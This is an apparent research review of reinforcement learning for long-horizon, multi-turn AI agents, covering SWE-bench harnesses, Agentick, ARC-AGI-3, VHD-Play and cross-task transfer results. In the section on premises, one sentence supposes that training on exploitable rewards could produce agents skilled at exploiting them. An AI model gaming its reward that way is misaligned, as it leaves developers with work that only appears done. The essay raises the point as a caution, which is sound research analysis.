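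A SWE-bench task specifies the issue, the starting code and the tests, but not how many turns the agent takes. The harness determines what the model sees and which actions it can take, and the training method determines what the model is rewarded for. Luo and colleagues treat the horizon as a property of the task and the available actions as a property of the environment, but in SWE-bench the harness can change both.

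*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes the usual setup for software engineering tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The hidden state is the whole software environment, including the files and running processes. The agent first sees only the issue. It can then search the project, open and edit files, and run commands, and it sees the output of each command before choosing the next.

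Suppose a user opens an issue because invoices show the wrong date, but doesn't name the faulty file. The agent searches for the code that formats dates, finds two candidates, and runs a small test to see which one the invoices use. This test is a probe in the same sense as in the door problem. An agent that had to write its whole change before looking at any code would be guessing, unless it already knew the project. Because the projects are public, a model may already know them from its training text, and it then has less to find out.

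*SWE-RL* (2025), by contrast, trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a single step of the repair process, without interaction. The prompt contained the full text of the relevant files, and the model wrote the change in one pass. In this form, repairing software is a contextual bandit problem, so Berseth's description is accurate.

Turn counts also vary widely among harnesses that allow interaction. *SWE-agent* (2024) introduced an early such harness. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested newer models and removed parts of the harness to see what changed.

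| Setup | Turns per task |
|---|---|
| *SWE-agent* with GPT-4, solved tasks only | Median 12, mean 14.7 |
| Nemotron-3 30B | Median 39 to 42 |
| Nemotron-3 30B, without planning | Median 5 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | Median 70 to 74 |
| Nemotron-3 550B, without planning | Median 108 |

Removing planning made the smaller model's runs much shorter because it often stopped before making any edit. The share of its runs that ended this way rose from 27.8% to 68.6%. The larger model kept working and took more turns. The number of turns can therefore reflect the agent's weaknesses as much as what the task requires.

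Comparing successful and failed runs leads to the same conclusion. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 checked tasks, were 18.5% longer than successful ones with one harness and 82.5% longer with another. Some of the extra turns probably came from harder tasks and some from agents that had stopped making progress.

Zhang mentions a setup with an average of about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per SWE-bench task. The survey cites *RAGEN* for these figures, but *RAGEN*'s four tasks do not include SWE-bench, so their origin is unclear. The turn count is plausible because it lies between the median turn counts of the two Nemotron models. The token count may be a limit rather than an average, because 131,000 tokens is a common maximum context length.

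SWE-bench in its usual form is thus neither single-turn nor short-horizon, and it is partially observable, but it still lacks much of what the critics want. As in the code-repair loop, most edits are easy to undo. An agent that reads ten unnecessary files also loses only some of its token limit, so it seldom has to decide whether a fact is worth finding out.

A trainer can add such a cost. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward when a run of n turns reaches a threshold L, with T as the maximum number of turns:

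penalty = (n − L) / (T − L)

If the threshold were 40 turns and the maximum 80, a successful run of 60 turns would earn 0.5 instead of 1. Each turn after the fortieth would reduce the reward by 0.025, so another test run would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. The agent would then face a choice much like whether to use a second probe, even though the dataset is the same.

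They also removed chance from the training data by running each task's tests 50 times and discarding tasks whose results varied, usually because of calls to outside services or small rounding differences. Berseth's claim about deterministic transitions is therefore nearly true here, partly because trainers prefer deterministic tasks. The claim about other agents is also correct, since *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) had to add a simulated user who inspects the agent's work and requests changes. Its trials average about seven user messages, and one of the longest had 27 messages and more than 1,000 agent steps.

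Reinforcement learning works in the interactive form. Golubev and colleagues started with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. It failed mostly because it formatted its commands badly. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs raised its score to 20.5%, and a first stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 35.7%. A second stage, with double the maximum number of turns and context length, raised it to 39.0%.

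The second stage is weaker evidence that longer episodes help. It also used harder problems and different settings. On two sets of newer tasks, the score changed from 36.5% to 35.0% and from 31.2% to 31.7%, both changes within the margin of error. The first stage improved results on all three sets by 10 to 15 points.

### What Agentick measures

Agentick contains 37 kinds of small grid-world task, in which an agent moves around a board and interacts with objects. A program generates a new layout for each episode at one of four difficulty levels. Berseth sorts the tasks into six categories:

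- **Navigation** (8 tasks), such as mazes and moving obstacles
- **Planning** (9), such as Sokoban and chains of keys and doors
- **Reasoning** (8), such as colouring a graph so that no neighbours match
- **Memory** (4), such as repeating a sequence or exploring in fog
- **Generalization** (3), such as inferring a rule from a few demonstrations
- **Multi-agent** (5), such as herding sheep or escaping pursuers

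The same state is available as a text grid, a description in words, a structured list, an image or raw numbers, so language models and conventional reinforcement-learning agents can play the same episodes.

The horizons of 20 to 800 are step limits, and a good player may need far fewer steps. One key-and-door puzzle has a limit of 200 steps, but the goal is 11 steps from the start and the keys and doors lie roughly along the way, so its intrinsic horizon is far shorter than its configured one.

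Not every task has the properties that Berseth says RLVR benchmarks lack. Sliding-tile puzzles and Lights Out, in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours, are normally deterministic and fully visible, so they reduce to contextual bandits, as Sokoban does. The fog, memory and multi-agent tasks are closer to what the critics want.

The main measure is the *oracle-normalized score* (ONS):

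ONS = (agent's return − random agent's return) / (oracle's return − random agent's return)

The return is the total reward of an episode, and the oracle is a program written to play that task well. If random play earns 2, the oracle earns 10 and the agent earns 6, the agent's score is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. An agent can score above 1 because some oracles are not optimal, especially in tasks with chance events. Each full evaluation has 3,700 episodes, with 25 for each task at each difficulty.

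The table gives results from the latest version of the paper. The fine-tuned model is Qwen3.5-4B trained on 250,000 examples of the oracles' moves.

| Category | Fine-tuned Qwen | GPT-5 mini | PPO | Qwen before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.568 | 0.456 | 0.250 | 0.223 |
| Planning | 0.557 | 0.334 | 0.402 | 0.313 |
| Reasoning | 0.445 | 0.131 | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Memory | 0.413 | 0.348 | 0.283 | 0.248 |
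| Generalization | 0.350 | 0.437 | 0.163 | 0.327 |
| Multi-agent | 0.348 | 0.150 | 0.432 | 0.134 |
| Overall | 0.447 | 0.309 | 0.287 | 0.228 |

The overall score is the average of the six category scores, so one generalization task counts three times as much as one planning task. Weighting all 37 tasks equally would give GPT-5 mini about 0.301 and PPO about 0.295, nearly a tie. The fine-tuned model would still lead with about 0.475.

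These agents were also trained very differently. PPO trained 148 separate small networks, one for each task at each difficulty, while GPT-5 mini had no training on Agentick. The fine-tuned model learned by copying expert moves. No language model in the paper was trained on Agentick by reinforcement learning, although Berseth calls this the benchmark's most promising use. The results don't yet show whether reinforcement learning on such tasks would teach a language model to act better.

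The PPO runs offer some evidence about credit assignment. With 500,000 training steps per task, PPO scored 0.226 when it received extra rewards along the way and 0.074 when it received a reward only at the end. This is a short run for a network trained from scratch, and a pretrained language model may depend less on intermediate rewards.

### Testing memory without a memory

Agentick's two built-in harnesses differ in whether they prompt a language model to reason before acting, but both give it only the current observation, even in the memory tasks. A model that sees a clue and walks away from it therefore has no record of the clue. A low score on these tasks could result from the model's poor memory or from the harness leaving out earlier turns.

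Yet the fine-tuned model got the best score in the memory category, 0.413, without seeing any history during training or testing. Much of that category must therefore be solvable without memory. One of its four tasks, for instance, mainly requires the agent to ignore nearby decoys and head for a distant goal.

Under the harness that allows reasoning, models are also instructed to write only two to four sentences, and the larger commercial models had a limit of 100 tokens per reply. At the hard level, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed every episode of five reasoning tasks, including Lights Out and graph colouring. Berseth suggests that prompting alone cannot produce systematic search, but four sentences leave almost no room for a search, and a model with no history would have to start again on every turn.

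Even this little reasoning raised the untrained Qwen's score from 0.023 to 0.228. After fine-tuning, reasoning made almost no difference (0.447 without it and 0.444 with it), presumably because the model had learned to pick moves directly.

All three commercial models were cheaper versions from their families, because the budget did not cover the flagships. Agentick's scores therefore come from small models with very little room to think and no memory, and are poor evidence of how well the strongest models handle long, uncertain tasks.

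### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence about the strongest models, because developers have tested them on it repeatedly. Its games are also turn-based and played on small grids, but the player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1% when the benchmark launched in March.

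Scores have since risen greatly, but they depend heavily on what the harness preserves from a model's earlier work. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
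|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores in two posts from that month: *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

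OpenAI had already found that memory made a large difference to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one setting that preserves the model's reasoning and another that condenses long conversations. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

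GPT-6 Astra's results follow the same pattern, with scores of 38.6% in the standard setup and 98.4% in the adapted one at medium reasoning effort. Raising effort to the highest level increased the standard score to 62.7%, but more effort hardly changed its score in the adapted setup. An agent that keeps losing its earlier conclusions has to work them out again, and more thinking on each turn can partly make up for that.

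ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the games' rules as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This took more than persistence, because exploring efficiently requires choosing informative actions. The result is strong evidence against the claim that current models cannot act well over many turns when important facts are hidden. It is weaker evidence about how well models handle chance, which ARC Prize does not list among the abilities the benchmark tests.

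An agent built on an open model can also score fairly well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on a Qwen model that runs on a single graphics card. The agent tries short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of a competition with strict hardware limits. The score isn't directly comparable with ARC Prize's results for the commercial models, which used a different set of games.

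The agent had no separately trained exploration policy and did not train on the test games. This suggests that a capable general model with good record-keeping can explore without special training. However, Frieder also used reinforcement learning on the agent's recorded runs for one of the selected submissions, and the underlying Qwen model may have had interactive training.

### What laboratories train on

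DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, fits the criticism well because its reinforcement learning used mainly one-turn problems. By contrast, Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (July 2025) describes a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model interacts with real and synthetic environments. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 (December 2025) describes more than 1,800 environments and about 85,000 prompts for training agents.

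RLVE shows that having many environments does not make the tasks interactive. But DeepSeek's environments include searching the web and repairing code in real projects, tasks that require the model to act on what it finds. OpenAI likewise said in May 2025 that it had trained the model behind its coding agent Codex by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of environments.

Academic research has also moved toward interactive tasks. Of the 56 main credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey, 21 are for reasoning within one answer, 31 are for interactive tasks or a mixture, and 4 are for several agents. Training material is also public. *SWE-Master* (2026) draws on four existing collections of software tasks with working environments. One of these collections covers more than 1,400 projects.

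The criticism therefore fits the public benchmarks that made RLVR popular, and the many studies that still compare training methods on them, better than it fits how laboratories now train agents. All of it applies to research that tests a new algorithm only on GSM8K and MATH, but a laboratory that trains on software repair and web search has already addressed the complaints about turns and hidden information.

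Much of this newer training still involves little chance. Golubev and colleagues discarded unreliable tests, and *AgentGym-RL* defines its tasks as deterministic. Interactive training can also consist mostly of tasks like software repair, where the agent can undo nearly everything. Outsiders can't easily judge how far this is true of the newest models, because laboratories rarely publish the mix of tasks they train on.

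## Does skill on written-out problems carry over to interactive tasks?

Laboratories would have less reason to build interactive environments if a model that can solve a written-out problem could also solve it by acting. To test this, Shen and colleagues at Alibaba gave their model the same problem in both forms in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (VHD-Play), the source of the seven-period budget task described earlier. The model averaged 0.96 out of 1 when the prompt contained the whole problem and 0.20 when it had to solve the problem by acting.

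### One problem in three forms

VHD-Play starts with the scoring, whereas builders of training environments usually write the environment first and then work out how to score it. A program draws the numbers for a standard optimization problem, such as stock control or delivery routing, and a conventional solver finds the best possible result. A language model, which has no part in the scoring, then uses a passage from a real document to invent a setting and writes at least ten software tools through which the player acts.

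In one of these environments, the player restocks three parts at a hardware warehouse for six days. A truck brings at most six units a day, and each day with an order incurs a fixed charge of 37.69. Unsold stock takes up space, and a missed sale can't be made up later. The player sees demand forecasts that may be wrong, but can look up a part's true demand for all six days.

The score compares the player's result u with two others:

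score = (u − u_0) / (u\* − u_0), with anything below 0 counted as 0

Here u\* is the best result possible with full information. For problems like this one, u_0 is the result of a default policy that trusts the forecasts and doesn't look anything up. In the warehouse, the default earns 22.74 and the best plan earns 45.01, so a player who earns 40 scores 17.26 / 22.27 = 0.78. A player who earns 20 and one who loses money both score 0.

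The written-out form gives the model all the numbers and asks for a complete answer. The first stateful form also gives it all the numbers, but the model has to act period by period through the tools. In the second stateful form, the model also has to look up the numbers. It can run Python code in all three.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with GRPO on stock control, routing and negotiation, always in the stateful form with hidden numbers. The table shows scores before and after training on five kinds of problem. The last three kinds were not in the training. (A knapsack problem asks which items to choose within a limit, and the two kinds of programming ask how much of each thing to choose.)

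| Problem | Written out | Stateful, numbers revealed | Stateful, numbers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock control | 0.976 → 0.999 | 0.469 → 0.968 | 0.449 → 0.912 |
| Routing | 0.897 → 0.965 | 0.226 → 0.889 | 0.148 → 0.866 |
| Knapsack | 0.984 → 0.996 | 0.132 → 0.948 | 0.117 → 0.843 |
| Linear programming | 0.978 → 1.000 | 0.161 → 0.732 | 0.143 → 0.661 |
| Quadratic programming | 0.975 → 1.000 | 0.168 → 0.836 | 0.162 → 0.795 |
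| Average | 0.962 → 0.992 | 0.231 → 0.875 | 0.204 → 0.815 |

### What the drop measures

Before training, the average score is 0.758 lower on the form with hidden numbers than on the written-out form. Nearly all of that gap, 0.731, appears when the model has to act, even with every number in view. Hiding the numbers lowers the score by another 0.027.

Hidden information may still matter, because a score of 0.231 can't fall much further, especially when everything worse than the default counts as 0. After training, scores have more room to fall, and hiding the numbers accounts for 0.060 of the remaining gap of 0.177, about a third. This explanation fits stock control less well. The untrained model scored 0.469 there with the numbers revealed, well above 0, and still lost only 0.020 when it had to look them up.

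Looking things up also has little downside in these five kinds of problem. It mainly uses turns, and the model has up to 1,000 of them, while the trained model's episodes average about 60, so the model can look up everything before it commits to anything.

The drop of 0.731 is the more surprising result. Transitions in VHD-Play are formally deterministic, so a model that knows the numbers could plan every period in advance, as in Sokoban. Its low score can't come from missing facts, chance or an inability to do the mathematics. The model must be failing either to treat the periods as one problem, as in the budget task, or to carry out a plan through the tools. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes or test how models cope with chance.

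These results are direct evidence for the claim about measuring, since they show that a model can score almost perfectly on written problems and very poorly on interactive versions of the same problems. The stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 0.999 on the written problems and 0.429 when the numbers were hidden, and on routing it did slightly worse than the untrained smaller model.

The experiment shows less about whether training carries over, because nobody trained a model on the written-out problems and then tested it on the stateful ones. This model already solved almost all of the written problems, so they would have left GRPO little to learn from. Training on the stateful problems closed most of the gap in only 34 updates, and the written scores rose slightly too.

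The trained model also ran code in more episodes, 79% compared with 50%. Shen and colleagues estimate that the increase in code use accounts for only 0.030 of an average gain of 0.443 across eight kinds of problem.

### Fourteen inspections

In some of the other tasks, the player has to pay for information. In one, the player can inspect up to 14 candidates, each for a fee, and then picks one. Both the untrained and trained models found the same leading candidate, worth 93.29, within the first few inspections. The untrained model decided to look at "a few more", inspected all 14, paid 134 in fees and picked the candidate it had already found. It ended with −40.71 and scored 0. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and ended with 66.29 and a score of 0.799. It reasoned that another inspection would be worth the fee only if it found a candidate worth far more than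 93.29, which is the same value-of-information calculation as in the two-door example.

This pair makes the training look more effective than it was, because the average score across all the tests of this task rose only from 0.310 to 0.376. Scores rose by 0.085, 0.147 and 0.256 on three other kinds of problem that were not in the training, where the player can look up only 60% of the items. On the three untrained kinds in the table, where lookups are unlimited, the average gain was 0.63.

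Some of this difference is unavoidable, since the score compares the player with someone who knows everything. In one counterexample, a task where the player uncovers options one at a time and can't go back, the score rose from 0.350 to 0.767. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the model had mostly learned to look everything up and then plan.

### A shop for a year

Shen and colleagues also tested the model on three benchmarks outside VHD-Play. In the longest, E-Commerce Bench, an agent runs online shops for 365 simulated days, with orders, returns, market events and delayed payments. The untrained model went bankrupt in one of five runs and ended with an average balance of 54,294. The trained model finished all five with an average of 182,844, ahead of Qwen3.7-Max's 165,224. The trained model's runs took 1,147 to 1,825 turns, about 20 to 30 times as many as its average episode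 in VHD-Play.

The gains on the other two were smaller. The model's average on ten tests of software tools rose from 61.25 to 64.08, and its score on 20 travel-planning tasks rose from 0.700 to 0.794.

Running a shop is fairly similar to the training, which included stock control, and several of the same researchers created E-Commerce Bench. All of these results come from a single training run. As a control, Shen and colleagues trained the same starting model, also for 34 updates, on 2,200 interactive tasks from an existing collection, EnvScaler. Practice on some interactive tasks doesn't automatically help with others. This model's travel planning score rose to 0.753, but its tool test score fell to 58.56 and its average final shop balance was 52,661, slightly below the untrained model's.

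### Training on mathematics alone

As a baseline for their work on solver rewards, Yuan and colleagues tested transfer directly by training a model only on mathematics and then evaluating it on interactive tasks. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no instruction tuning, 100 updates on mathematics problems. Its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 1.3% to 11.6%. On WebShop, its partial-credit score rose from 8.3 to 21.8, but the share of attempts in which it bought exactly the right product fell from 0.9% to 0.5%.

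So mathematics training can improve a model's results on interactive tasks, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better decision-making, because the untrained model had a more basic problem. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test in the same paper with four options per question, it scored 7.0%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the grader could read. After mathematics training, it scored 35.5%.

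Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the same untrained model on the same questions. It scored 43.4% both before and after their own mathematics training. Differences in prompting and grading are the most likely reason that the other paper found a 28-point gain and this one found none. ALFWorld also requires commands in a fixed format, so some of the ten-point gain there could come from learning to finish an answer properly.

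Better formatting doesn't explain all of the transfer from mathematics. Yin and colleagues examined the errors on MATH-500 and found that the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while formatting errors were rare even before training. Mathematics training also raised the model's HumanEval score from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training set contained almost no programming problems.

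Yet they got nearly the same result, 82.3%, by training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model that was never given a correct answer. So whatever improved the model's programming was not specific to mathematics. Yuan and colleagues made no such comparison, so we can't tell whether training on mathematics improved performance on ALFWorld more than other training would have.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) compares a range of trained models and finds that practice carries over best between similar kinds of reasoning. Models trained only on mathematics gained 4.77 points on code, and models trained only on code gained 15.44 points on mathematics. Training on either or both lowered the average on tasks that depend on knowledge by 0.27 points. All of these tasks are written problems, so the results don't directly measure whether the training helps with interactive tasks.

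Mathematics can also be made interactive. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trains agents only on mathematics problems, lets them run code while solving them, and then tests them in other domains. It uses a standardized tool interface so that what the agents learn is less tied to mathematics. The agents practice acting on the results of code they have just run, even though every problem has one checkable answer.

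### Thinking too much

Reasoning skill helps with some long tasks. For example, DeepSeek-R1 could do long sums that its base model could not. But habits that suit math problems can cause problems when a model acts as an agent.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that its model often checks its own work repeatedly, which makes its episodes exceed the context limit of 128,000 tokens. This lowered its scores on tests of software tool use, especially on tasks involving GitHub and web browsers. Rechecking a mathematics answer does little except use up tokens, but an agent needs the same space for the results of its tool calls, so it can run out of room before it finishes the task.

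The harness can make the problem worse. R1's standard setup discarded the model's earlier reasoning whenever a new message arrived, so when the model used tools, it had to think through the whole task again after every call. DeepSeek changed the setup to keep the reasoning until the user sends another message, much like the setting that helped OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3.

Written reasoning sometimes makes no visible difference. V3.2 solved between 72% and 74% of SWE-bench Verified across several harnesses, and it stayed within that range with its written reasoning switched off.

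DeepSeek argues that V3.2's reasoning strategies carry over to new situations because the model did well with tools that were not in its training. That is plausible, but the paper's own comparison suggests that the model's practice in DeepSeek's synthetic tool environments explains the result. Reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone improved results on tau2-Bench and two other tests of tool use, while reinforcement learning on only code and search did not.

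### From one interactive task to another

Weak transfer from mathematics would matter less if transfer between interactive tasks were weak too. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, a question-answering task with search results, a crafting game and a grid world.

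Training in ALFWorld raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score there from 13.2% to 91.8%, but its average in the other four environments rose by only 4.9 points. Across all ten combinations of model and training environment, the average change in the other four environments ranged from −3.2 to +6.7 points. In the worst single case, training the 7-billion-parameter model in the grid world cut its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3.

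Training the smaller model on WebShop was the most helpful preparation for ALFWorld, adding 9.9 points. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics training added 10.3. The models and test conditions differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that mathematics is a much worse preparation for household tasks than shopping.

Transfer was strong within one environment. The larger model's score on the harder WebShop tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5 after training on only the easier ones. Much of what these models learned seems to have been how a particular environment works.

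Broader training may do better. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained a model on 363 office-type tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. Successful runs typically take 30 to 40 turns. The starting model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, rarely solved any of the tasks, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 3,000 high-scoring runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The table shows the percentage scores before and after both stages.

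| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks of the same kind | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| tau2-Bench | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (longer software repairs) | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The result on SWE-Bench Pro is the most interesting, because the training included no software engineering. The gain of 5.8 points is about 42 more tasks out of 731. The trained model also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, although no part of the reward was for testing. It added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416.

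The model may have picked up the testing habit from Kimi K2.6, which presumably had plenty of software training. Mehta and colleagues did only one full training run and did not measure the two stages separately, so the gains can't be credited to reinforcement learning. The reward also gave low-scoring runs up to 0.40 just for using tools and finishing normally, which may have taught the model to give up less often. Toolathlon, the outside benchmark with the largest gain, shares some tools with the training tasks.

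These tasks also have no element of chance. Of the original 430 tasks, the researchers dropped 27 that relied on outside services with usage limits or did not run deterministically.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) removes the doubt about copying by using reinforcement learning alone. After training on 1,700 coding tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code improved on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points. The 20-point gain was four more tasks out of 20, on a test of builds that take several hours. Two of the tests used harnesses that the model had not used in training, so it had learned more than how to operate one set of tools. This transfer was still from coding to other coding tasks, but the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a wider effect, in which large-scale training on interactive coding also improved other agent tasks, mathematics and general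 reasoning.

### From games back to mathematics

Transfer can also run from interactive tasks to written-out problems. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a small poker game with a hidden card and a few rounds of betting. Each model played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. The training contained no mathematics problems.

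Training Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play games raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. Fine-tuning it instead on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for habits that appeared in both the games and the mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

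Practice on Kuhn poker alone produced most of the gain, with an average of 43.4%. The game has hidden information and chance but lasts only a few turns, so the benefit did not come from a long horizon.

The gains were much smaller for models that had already had further training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model distilled from R1 rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. The untrained Qwen was again failing at basics. It won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. After training, it won 59.5% of its games against Gemini across six games, three of which were new to it. An instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6%, so ordinary instruction tuning may account for much of the base model's gain from self-play.

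### New abilities or better odds

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. Yue and others argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that on mathematics, RLVR mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve sometimes. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained model scored higher when k was small, but the base model caught up when k was large.

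In contrast, Yin and colleagues found that their mathematics-trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one on 90 AIME problems at every number of attempts tested, up to 32. That may be too few attempts for the untrained model to catch up.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on an interactive task, answering questions using a search tool. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the untrained model solved 77 out of 100 at least once in 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 81. With a single attempt, the trained model did slightly worse, solving 33.5% compared with the untrained model's 36.3%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the agent can do.

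That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few questions. The trained model gained five and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. After the same training, the model still solved 84 of 100 MATH-500 problems, but it had gained three and lost three. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts in 53% of cases.

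The comparison with fine-tuning is more convincing. A model trained to copy expert searches on the same 200 problems solved only 73 of the 100 questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, including all but one of those 73. The copying model also tried fewer different sequences of searches, about 15 per question compared with 46.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to reweighting, meaning that training made some of the model's existing strategies more probable. Shen and colleagues suggest something similar for VHD-Play, because the trained and untrained models differ by only 0.089 nats per token (a measure of how far apart their probabilities are). But this difference accumulates, so a typical 100-token passage from the trained model would be about 7,300 times less probable under the untrained one.

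If reweighting is the right explanation, mathematics training can improve an agent by making useful habits, such as checking a result or working through cases, more common. It would do little for habits that never affect the reward on a mathematics problem, such as asking for a missing fact or stopping a search when continuing is no longer worthwhile.

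## The argument for richer environments, premise by premise

Weak transfer from written problems is a reason to build interactive environments only if people want models to do work that resembles those environments, and only if training in them does more good than harm. The full argument has four premises:

1. Much of the work that people give to models involves long runs of dependent decisions, hidden facts and chance.
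2. Training without these properties leaves models weak at such work.
3. Developers can build environments that have these properties and give trustworthy rewards.
4. The gains from training in these environments outweigh the costs and risks.

The argument needs all four premises. For example, if the rewards are easy to exploit, training on long tasks could produce agents that are good at exploiting them, no matter how much people need agents for long tasks.

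### What real work demands

Two essays from 2025 argue that current training and testing look too little like real work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) object that language models mostly work in short episodes and carry little or nothing from one to the next. They want agents to learn from continuous experience over months or years. A health assistant, for instance, could track a user's sleep and activity through a wearable device and adjust its advice to long-term trends. Some of its steps might have no benefit at first, or even do slight harm, and still serve the long-term goal.

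Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as exam results or a resting heart rate. If human experts instead score advice before anyone has followed it, they can't reward good strategies that they underrate.

Silver and Sutton's essay only partly supports the case for richer training environments. One of its main examples of learning from experience comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, which follows fixed rules. Silver and Sutton also point out that earlier agents mastered simulated worlds, from Go to StarCraft, but did not progress to open-ended real-world problems. They want agents to learn in the real world, and a training environment that resets for every episode is still a simulator.

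In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao (2025) asks why the economy had hardly changed even though AI had outscored most people on bar exams and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yao attributes this to basic differences between tests and work. In a typical test, an agent receives a task, works alone and gets a score, while a customer service worker talks with the customer throughout. Tests also treat tasks as independent. An engineer at Google gets better at fixing a codebase as she comes to know it, but an agent that fixes many issues in the same project starts from nothing each time.

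Simulated customers, like those in tau2-Bench, are a response to the complaint that the agent works alone. Another complaint, that tasks are independent of one another, isn't on Berseth's list. It also applies to Agentick, where every episode has a new layout. An environment could have hundreds of turns and many chance events without testing whether an agent learns from one task to the next.

One objection to this premise is that a lot of valuable work is well specified and easy to reset. Programmers work on copies, run tests and have a colleague review a change before release. An analyst can rebuild a spreadsheet from the source data. Organizations arrange work this way to limit the damage from mistakes, and they can do the same for agents. If an agent prepares a payment and a person sends it, the person takes the binding action. Practice on tasks like code repair may then be enough.

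This is a good reason to doubt that all valuable work needs richer training, but the arrangement has limits. Every approval takes a person's time, so an agent that needs many approvals saves less work. Some tasks, such as negotiating with a supplier, consist largely of binding actions.

Work is also often less well specified than it looks. *UI-Mate* (Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, 2026) presents an agent that operates desktop software by looking at the screen. The team observes that office workers rarely mention their templates, naming conventions or preferred formats, because writing them down could take as long as doing the job. On 33 long office tasks, giving the agent one recording of a successful run of the same task raised the rate of full success from 17.2% to 35.4%. The recordings showed much of the solution as well as the unstated preferences.

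The premise therefore holds for some valuable work but not all of it. The value of richer environments depends partly on how much of that work the premise covers, and neither essay tries to measure that share.

### What the transfer evidence supports

The claim that training without these properties leaves models weak goes beyond the evidence. The gap VHD-Play found between written and interactive scores is a result about evaluation, not training, and none of the transfer studies trained models equally on the written-out and stateful forms of the same problems.

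The evidence supports a narrower claim, that training on one kind of interactive task usually makes a model much better at that kind but often doesn't improve it at others.

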